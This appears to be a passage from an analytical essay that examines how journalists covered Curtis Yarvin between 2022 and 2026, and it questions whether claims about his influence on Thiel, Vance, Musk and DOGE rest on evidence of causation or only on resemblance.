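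One argument for the interview is that prominent conservatives were listening to Yarvin, which is why Steven Taylor, writing at Outside the Beltway, thought it worth attention. Another is that Yarvin didn't need the Times to reach the right, since he had already appeared on Tucker Carlson's and Charlie Kirk's shows. The interview also led other people to look at him. On the forum Democratic Underground, where a user called Celerity (2025) posted part of it, readers reported that Rachel Maddow had devoted her television programme on 28 January to Yarvin and his ties to the administration.

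Kofman happened to have lunch with Yarvin on the day the interview came out, and his comments to her support the critics. He was relieved. He told her he had mainly wanted to avoid damaging any of his relationships and, second, to reach Times readers, who shared his cultural background. His phone was filling up with messages, some congratulating him on how he looked. The Times was right to cover him by January 2025, but the question-and-answer format let him achieve both aims. Readers who missed Bouie's column could still believe that Roosevelt had threatened Congress.

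Politico published its own interview on 30 January. Yarvin told Ian Ward that he had met Vance only once since the election, at a party, where Vance greeted him with "Yarvin, you reactionary fascist". Duran reprinted the exchange in *J.D. Vance calls Curtis Yarvin a 'reactionary fascist'* and said it was "mind-blowing" that serious publications let Yarvin "babble on" without analysing how his ideas were playing out in government. The anecdote spread quickly, although it rests on Yarvin's word. He told Ward that Vance hadn't meant it "in a bad way" or in a good way either, but Kofman's profile, which credited Politico, later described it as a friendly greeting.

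### The New Yorker profile

Kofman's profile came out in The New Yorker in June 2025, and the journal Nueva Sociedad published a Spanish translation, *El complot neorreaccionario de Curtis Yarvin* (2025). She spent far more time with Yarvin than Marchese did, seeing him in Washington, California, London and the south of France. She also talked to people with no reason to flatter him, including former classmates, a former employee, his first girlfriend and his former fiancée, Lydia Laurenson, who had vetted Pogue.

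The night before the inauguration, she drove Yarvin to the "Coronation Ball" at the Watergate Hotel, which his publisher, Passage Press, was hosting. The organisers had refused to admit her and most other journalists, so she walked in with two of his friends. Inside, Anton was mixing with venture capitalists and far-right activists, and Steve Bannon had given the main speech. Security escorted her out about half an hour later.

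Her most valuable evidence is a set of private emails between Thiel and Yarvin, who corresponded confidentially after meeting at Thiel's house. In 2014 Thiel asked Yarvin how dangerous it would be if people linked the two of them. He consoled himself that their opponents wouldn't believe in a conspiracy even if they saw one, and that anyone who pointed out such links would look crazy. Before a book tour that year, Thiel asked how to handle questions about women in technology, and Yarvin suggested turning the question back on the interviewer.

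Kofman found that Thiel had asked Yarvin for coaching, at least on how to deal with reporters, which gives some support to Yarvin's old boast of "coaching Thiel". It does not show that Yarvin shaped Thiel's politics, since Thiel had written that he had given up on democracy before the two met.

She adds that Yarvin met Vance through Thiel in 2015, and that Andreessen exchanged messages and had breakfast with Yarvin long before backing Trump in public. But much of her reporting shows Yarvin looking for favours. In February 2025 he again asked Andreessen's firm for money for Urbit, his software project. In April he took a senior State Department official a plan for who should fill the American pavilion at the Venice Biennale, an art exhibition. His advice on dealing with powerful men, borrowed from Lord Chesterfield, was never to bother them and never to let them forget you exist. Kofman's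 reporting gives some support to Bouie's earlier description of him as a flatterer.

The profile portrays Yarvin harshly, as a man who talks in monologues and often bursts into tears. Renaud Camus, the French writer behind the "great replacement" theory, had him to lunch and wrote in his online diary that Yarvin had talked for five hours, stopping only to cry. Laurenson described him as domineering and cruel in arguments. Yarvin conceded that he might have seemed controlling but denied having been deliberately cruel.

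Yarvin also tried to manage Kofman's profile of him. He sent her nine messages objecting to the word "extreme", though he had boasted to her that he was more extreme than anyone in the administration. One morning she woke to 28 messages about her methods, which he considered careless and not confrontational enough. He wondered whether she was too stupid to understand his ideas, proposed that they record a debate about race to test whether she was human, and finally said he would try to stop publication. In 2013, after TechCrunch exposed his identity, he had advised a friend who wanted revenge on journalists to say and do nothing.

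Kofman expected to find Yarvin celebrating Trump's first months. Instead, he dismissed them as a "vibes coup", too timid to last, and feared a backlash. He thought DOGE was too libertarian and the tariffs weren't mercantilist enough. When immigration agents arrested students over their political opinions, he objected only that the agents looked like thugs and would provoke resistance.

This is hard to reconcile with the profile's larger claim that Yarvin engineered the intellectual source code of Trump's second term. Kofman is more careful elsewhere, saying he is far from the Rasputin that some people online imagine. But like Wilson, she relies partly on resemblance. In an April 2024 post, Yarvin proposed emptying Gaza of Palestinians and rebuilding it as a luxury resort. Trump proposed almost the same thing in February 2025, but nothing in the profile shows that he or anyone advising him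 on Gaza had read the post.

Duran, who had been angry about the interviews, was delighted with the profile, and called it "a disaster for Yarvin" in *New Yorker shrinks Curtis Yarvin down to size*. The blogger who had found the Times too soft was less pleased, and wrote in *Curtis Yarvin’s Plot Against America* that so much background gave Yarvin too much attention. The profile partly answered a complaint from April, when Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) accused major outlets of overlooking the scientific racism behind Yarvin's ideas. Kofman covered it in some detail, and reported that Yarvin had endorsed "race science" by name as recently as December 2024.

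### How the headlines changed

Editors usually write headlines and subheadings, which are therefore better evidence of how outlets promoted the articles than of what the reporters believed. Vox's 2022 profile has appeared under two titles, and the longer one is used here.

| Date | Outlet | Headline | Subheading |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Vanity Fair | "Inside the New Right, Where Peter Thiel Is Placing His Biggest Bets" | In print, the New Right is "ready to burn it down" |
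| October 2022 | Vox | "Curtis Yarvin wants American democracy toppled. He has some prominent Republican fans" | – |
| July 2024 | The New Republic | "Where J.D. Vance Gets His Weird, Terrifying Techno-Authoritarian Ideas" | An "obscure software developer" inspires both Vance and Thiel |
| December 2024 | The Guardian | "He’s anti-democracy and pro-Trump" (first half) | "Key figures in the incoming administration" follow him |
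| January 2025 | The New York Times | "Curtis Yarvin Says Democracy Is Done. Powerful Conservatives Are Listening" | The podcast's description calls him "once-fringe" |
| January 2025 | Politico | "Curtis Yarvin's Ideas Were Fringe. Now They're Coursing Through Washington" | A conversation about Vance, Trump and "the end of democracy" |
| June 2025 | The New Yorker | "Curtis Yarvin’s Plot Against America" | A monarchy "once seemed like a joke"; now the right is "ready to bend the knee" |

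These are prominent articles, not a full count of the coverage, and not every outlet's coverage changed in the same way. VICE's *The Dark Dreams of Curtis Yarvin, Trump 2.0’s Big Tech Preachertroll* said in its subheading that people were hailing him as a prophet, but that "it’s not quite that deep".

Part of the change followed events. In 2022 Yarvin's best-known political friends were two Senate candidates. By the end of January 2025 one of them was vice president and Anton was at the State Department, so an editor who wrote "prominent Republican fans" in 2022 could accurately write "powerful conservatives" in 2025.

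The verbs in the coverage also changed, and events explain less of this change. Vox said Yarvin had fans, which means only that some people liked his work. Two years later, a Guardian headline described him as "influencing the next US administration", and Politico described his ideas as "coursing through Washington". These are causal claims, which need evidence that officials acted because of him. By November 2025, the coverage had itself become part of the story of his rise. RealClearBooks' *The Fantasy of the CEO-Monarch* (2025) called him the "court philosopher of the New Right" and noted that the Times and The New Yorker had "showered" him with attention.

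Much of the evidence was older than the headlines suggested. The Guardian and the Times both relied on Anton's May 2021 podcast, and the Times also played Vance's podcast from that September. Kofman's emails were new to the public, but the most revealing dated from 2014.

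## Did the press overstate Yarvin's influence?

To say that Yarvin influenced the government can mean at least four things, and they need different kinds of evidence:

1. Powerful people have read him. A quotation or a recommendation is enough to show this.
2. They know him. A reporter needs witnesses, messages or an admission.
3. They do things that resemble his proposals. Anyone can check this by putting the proposal next to the act.
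4. They did those things because of him. This needs some reason to think they would have acted differently if he had never started a blog.

There is plenty of evidence that powerful people read Yarvin and that a few of them know him, but very little that any of them acted because of him. Many readers will still take a headline about his influence to mean that they did.

### Who reads him, and who knows him

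The strongest evidence that officials read Yarvin appeared in the Washington Post on 8 May 2025, in Jamison and Dwoskin's *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it*. They spoke to two people who had advised DOGE. One said that Yarvin had offered "the most crisp articulation" of DOGE's purpose, and that the point was to "lessen the power of the cathedral". Someone who uses this language has almost certainly read some Yarvin, or spends time with people who have. The article also quotes an adviser calling it "an open secret that everyone in policymaking roles has read Yarvin". That claim is harder to accept, because the adviser was anonymous and couldn't know what every policymaker had read.

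The New Yorker's profile repeated the remark, in a passage quoted in *The Philosopher Crackpot Who Hates Democracy and Influences Powerful Tech Bros* (2025) on Diane Ravitch's blog. The passage adds that Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff, had quote-tweeted Yarvin, though that shows only that Miller had read a tweet. The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin’s Cranky Yearnings* repeated the "open secret" line but upgraded its source to a "senior adviser". In The Nerd Reich's *'Yarvin is the brain' behind DOGE, Washington Post reports* (2025), Gil Duran wrote that the Post had confirmation from "Trump administration officials", although the Post had described them only as advisers to DOGE. Someone who read all four articles might think that four sets of reporters had independently discovered the same thing.

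In July 2025, The New York Times' *Elon Musk consulted Curtis Yarvin, right-wing thinker, on third party* reported that Musk had talked to Yarvin about starting a new party, the America Party, citing two people briefed on the conversation. This is decent evidence that Musk took Yarvin seriously. It doesn't show that he took any advice, and the two men disagreed about some basics, such as whether to automate voting with phone apps, as Yarvin wants, or use paper ballots counted by hand, as Musk wants. The conversation also can't explain DOGE, because Yarvin had told the Post that spring that he had never met Musk. By late December, Mediaite's *Philosopher Who Influenced JD Vance Calls the Trump Administration a ‘Tragedy’* was describing Yarvin as "a close associate" of Musk, a strong claim to base on one reported conversation.

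Statements from Yarvin's famous readers, which CNN collected in 2025, make him sound much less important than press coverage does. An adviser to Vance denied that Vance and Yarvin were close and said they had met "like once". Thiel had told The Atlantic in 2023 that he didn't think Yarvin's ideas would "work", though he found him an "interesting and powerful" historian. Andreessen had posted on X that one can read "Yarvin without becoming a monarchist".

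The figure of one meeting between Yarvin and Vance is too low. Pogue saw them together at NatCon in 2021. Yarvin told Jamison and Dwoskin that he first met Vance at social gatherings when Vance worked for Thiel, and that they spoke briefly at a party at Thiel's Washington mansion on inauguration weekend. But a handful of meetings over a decade is not a close relationship. In July 2024, Yarvin wrote that he had "barely even met" Vance and called him a "random normie politician", according to The Independent's *Commentator who reportedly influenced JD Vance’s politics calls Trump admin a ‘failure’*. When Marchese suggested that people overstated the friendship, Yarvin replied that it was "definitely overstated".

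Yarvin had obvious reasons to play down his influence, since friendship with a monarchist does not help a vice president politically. But in private he had boasted of "coaching Thiel". Danielle Allen, a Harvard political philosopher who debated him in 2025, told the Post she wasn't sure he was "a reliable witness to his own views". His own statements are therefore poor evidence of how much influence he had.

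His account of how his ideas spread is more useful, because it fits what other people say. He told Marchese that they circulate "mostly through the staffers", meaning younger people who spend their lives online. When asked to name anyone involved in the transition, he named Andreessen, to whom he had sent a diary entry about Franklin Roosevelt. He doubted that the people he knew in Silicon Valley wanted a monarchy, but thought they had all stopped treating Harvard and the New York Times as sources of wisdom. Thiel and Andreessen say something similar about themselves.

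DOGE staffers may have been the main route for Yarvin's influence. beSpacific's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026) summarises a Washington Post analysis that found nearly two dozen people hired or vetted through DOGE still in government, including the Pentagon's chief data officer. To use this as evidence of Yarvin's influence, a reporter would have to find out which of them had read him and what they did differently as a result.

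### Did RAGE lead to DOGE's dismissals?

DOGE is the best test of the larger claim, because Yarvin had a slogan for firing government employees 13 years before Musk started firing them.

Some of the people involved in DOGE had read Yarvin, if the Post's sources are right, but his personal ties to it were weaker. Jamison and Dwoskin reported that he was not directly advising DOGE. He did know Andreessen, who helped recruit its staff, according to two people familiar with how it began. This is probably the strongest link between Yarvin and DOGE, though Andreessen says he isn't a monarchist.

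The Bulwark found a story that Yarvin posted in early 2021, in which the "master of not one but two groundbreaking companies" takes over a failing state and brings along "hardcore West Coast thugs" who know nothing about government. The resemblance to Musk is striking at first.

But Yarvin and Musk disagreed about how to treat civil servants. Yarvin wrote in 2008 that if the government offered them all retirement on full pay, nine out of ten would accept and "lick your hand like golden retrievers". He wanted to replace the regime, not to save money, and he told Marchese that the old regime's employees would need delicate and respectful treatment, because "winning means these are your people now". DOGE promised savings of $2 trillion, fell far short, and forced thousands of people from their jobs in a way that made enemies of many who stayed. Yarvin complained to the Post about the treatment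 of government-funded scientists in particular, whom he would have won over with more money and less paperwork.

Reporters have tended to blur such differences. Jamison and Dwoskin wrote that Vance had cited Yarvin in 2021, "specifically referring to RAGE", but Vance doesn't use the term in the podcast remarks they quote, and his plan for the agencies differed from Yarvin's.

The dismissals might have happened without Yarvin. The historian Joshua Tait, who has studied him closely, told the Post that DOGE "would have been created, probably, regardless". Tait still thinks Yarvin "does own DOGE", because Yarvin spent years writing a justification for it. That makes Yarvin partly responsible in a moral sense, but it doesn't mean he caused it.

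Another good explanation for DOGE is the conservative campaign against the federal bureaucracy, which began long before Yarvin had a blog. In his newsletter, Read Max, Max Read traces the obsession back 40 years and asks whether DOGE is a watered-down RAGE or more of the same business-led campaign. Before DOGE, Trump had signed Schedule F in 2020, and the Heritage Foundation had written Project 2025. Even Duran, who calls Yarvin the clear inspiration for DOGE, notes in The Nerd Reich's *Elon Musk’s War With White House Tests MAGA-Tech Pact* that a purge of the government "also appears in Project 2025". If the religious right, Trump's own advisers and Silicon Valley investors all wanted a purge, Yarvin's influence isn't needed to explain why one happened.

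The DOGE advisers made a narrower claim that is easier to believe. One said that people had used "the Curtis theory" to "empower people on the ground to actually do stuff". In other words, some of Musk's lieutenants had come to see budget cuts as part of a larger struggle. That would be real influence, because people who think they are overthrowing a corrupt ruling class will probably cut deeper and hesitate less than people who think they are trimming a budget. But neither adviser pointed to a firing or programme closure that would not have happened otherwise.

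The article's most quoted line, "Yarvin is the brain", loses important context when quoted alone. The speaker had just said that Musk, Vance, Trump and the others did not sit around a dinner table at Mar-a-Lago and decide to "instantiate the ideas of Curtis Yarvin". Duran's headline kept the reference to the brain but left out this qualification.

Yarvin himself disowned DOGE, comparing it to an orchestra of chimpanzees trying to play Wagner. When a young critic told him after his debate with Allen that Musk was "fulfilling the neo-reactionary dream", he answered, "I wish."

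In a late December 2025 post, which Mediaite quotes at length, Yarvin called Trump's second term "a tragedy" and wrote that it had "already lost". He wrote that it had begun with "Rubicon energy", a reference to the river Caesar crossed to seize power, and had wasted it. He thought Trump did not really want full power and was afraid of it. By then, he wrote, the administration was "too well-integrated with the permanent government", a line The Independent also quoted.

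Yarvin had strong evidence that the administration was not carrying out his programme. His plan had called for Harvard and the New York Times to close by April, and both were still open. He also wanted a monarch who would end the culture war and rule for everyone, including progressives, and Trump clearly did not fit that description. These facts are weaker evidence about whether Yarvin influenced parts of what the administration did. Writers often dislike what their admirers make of their books, and The Bulwark suspects that Yarvin was also protecting his reputation from DOGE's failures.

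### Cover, permission and bad writing

Read Max mainly argued, in the week of Trump's inauguration, that journalists often have the direction of influence backwards. Read thinks Thiel wants power anyway and Yarvin supplies "some level of intellectual cover". He compares Yarvin to a much-hyped baseball prospect who still can't make the team. Thiel had given up on democracy before he met Yarvin, which supports Read's argument. Read's claim that the administration wasn't pursuing a meaningfully "Yarvinite" programme has less support, because he made it when the administration was only days old, before DOGE's mass dismissals.

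He also warns that almost anything Trump, Musk or Thiel does could come from greed, convenience or some older kind of conservatism, so a matching Yarvin post proves little. This is right, but if the evidence can't show that Yarvin influenced Thiel, it also can't show that Yarvin merely supplied excuses.

The Bulwark argues that Yarvin gave the tech right permission rather than new ideas. It describes a "permission structure" as a set of justifications that lets people change their views and behaviour, and says Yarvin provided one for distrusting mainstream experts, making deep cuts to government, and tolerating an autocratic president. Like VICE, whose subheading played down talk of him as a prophet, it doubts that he has "real, specific influence" on policy.

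Andreessen is the obvious candidate for someone who needed permission. He had long been a political moderate, he cites Yarvin, and he became a Trump donor. But The Bulwark also notes that opposing regulation was convenient for Silicon Valley companies, and that could have drawn an investor to Trump without any theory. Permission is probably the most plausible kind of influence anyone has proposed for Yarvin, but it is very hard to prove, since a convert would more or less have to admit that he would otherwise have held back.

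In *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin*, Zack Beauchamp (2026) argues that Yarvin's writing resembles argument but has no substance. His main example is Yarvin's post on the November 2026 midterms, which the Republicans lost. Yarvin writes there that in America "parties are armies" and an election is a war, a contest for power. Beauchamp replies that every election is a contest for power, and that if Yarvin means American elections are more warlike than Sweden's, he never explains how. Yarvin also predicts, again without evidence, that a Democratic victory in 2028 would probably produce a permanent one-party state.

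Even if all of Beauchamp's criticisms are right, Yarvin could still be influential, and Beauchamp grants that he became an influence on Vance, Thiel and Musk. For Musk, Beauchamp links to the report of that single conversation about a third party. Powerful people accept bad arguments as readily as anyone else, especially flattering ones. The emptiness of Yarvin's writing may even help, because "RAGE" and "the Cathedral" are easy to pick up without the reasoning behind them, and people can read their existing beliefs into a vague essay.

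The quality of Yarvin's writing matters to whether officials were using it as a blueprint, because nobody can follow meaningless instructions. But Beauchamp was judging two essays from 2026, too late to have inspired DOGE. Some of Yarvin's older material, like the plan he described to Vox in 2022, is specific enough to follow, though the administration did not act on most of it.

Rosenberg (2026), in *Reactionary Bricolage*, an article in *Theory, Culture and Society*, finds something new in the way Yarvin combines anti-democratic theory with a picture of society as a computer system. Rosenberg and Beauchamp disagree sharply about the merits of Yarvin's writing, but both assume he is influential.

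Ava Kofman, who spent more time with Yarvin than most of these critics, discussed her profile of him on a New Yorker podcast, *The Man Who Thinks Trump Should Be King* (2025). She said that his influence on the right is great and "maybe can't be overstated", but that he gets many of his ideas from talking to powerful people in Silicon Valley and Washington. The second remark makes the first much harder to establish. If Yarvin writes up what he hears from investors, his posts will resemble what those investors later do even if none of them reads the posts, so a similarity between a post and a policy doesn't show who copied whom.

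### Or did the press arrive too late?

Duran has made the opposite complaint for years. In February 2025, three weeks into DOGE's work, he wrote that the political press was failing to tell the public that Musk was "taking a systematic approach" that people had outlined in public long before. The blog post *'Reboot' Revealed* relayed his complaint. When the Post's article appeared in May, he called it "absurd" that newspapers with such large budgets were "so late to the game".

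He is right about the timing. In 2022, Vox explained Yarvin's plans for the civil service, but the Post didn't report on what DOGE staff were reading until DOGE was winding down. That reporting would have been far more useful in February.

The Nerd Reich's dispute with newspapers is partly about proof. It quotes the writer Masha Gessen against the "pedantic insistence" on reporting only what reporters have empirically proven, at the expense of facts supported by "logical, intellectual evidence". On this view, if a man publishes a plan and a government then does something similar, a newspaper should connect the two. It should certainly tell readers about the plan. But by the same standard, the Heritage Foundation also inspired DOGE, and readers would still not know who did what.

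Duran's 2026 book, *The Nerd Reich: Silicon Valley Fascism and the War on Democracy*, makes a much larger case. *Trump White House Captured by Tech Oligarchs* (Legal AF, 2026) summarizes the book as arguing that technology billionaires came to power under Trump, control key parts of his administration, and created Vance and plan to make him president. "Created" is a strong word, since Vance had to win an election in Ohio. These claims are easier to investigate than the effect of a blog because donations, jobs and appointments leave records, and most of them could be true even if Yarvin had never written anything.

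Both complaints about the press can therefore be right. It could have been slow to notice what rich men in Silicon Valley were doing and also have overstated the influence of Yarvin, a blogger they liked. The second mistake may have made the first worse, because a monarchist makes a more interesting story than a list of new hires. Jamison and Dwoskin had two sources saying that Andreessen helped recruit DOGE's staff, but gave this half a sentence in a long article about Yarvin.

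Byline Times complained instead that major outlets passed over Yarvin's race science. That is a fair criticism of Vox but less so of the Post, whose reporters quoted Yarvin writing in 2009 that programmes meant to help Black Americans were a recipe for "absolute human garbage". He told them he would phrase it differently today but still believed in "tremendous inborn differences" between groups of people. The Post didn't report whether the DOGE advisers who admired him shared that belief, which matters more than whether they liked his views on bureaucracy.

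In October 2026, Duran renewed his complaint in *Antichrist, Hitler and JD Vance's 2028 problem* (Duran, 2026), writing that the mainstream press had barely asked Vance about Yarvin's recent praise of Hitler as a genius. Duran calls Yarvin one of Vance's "mentors", which no one has shown. But Duran is right that reporters should ask. Vance himself brought up Yarvin in 2021, and he could say which of Yarvin's ideas he still agrees with.
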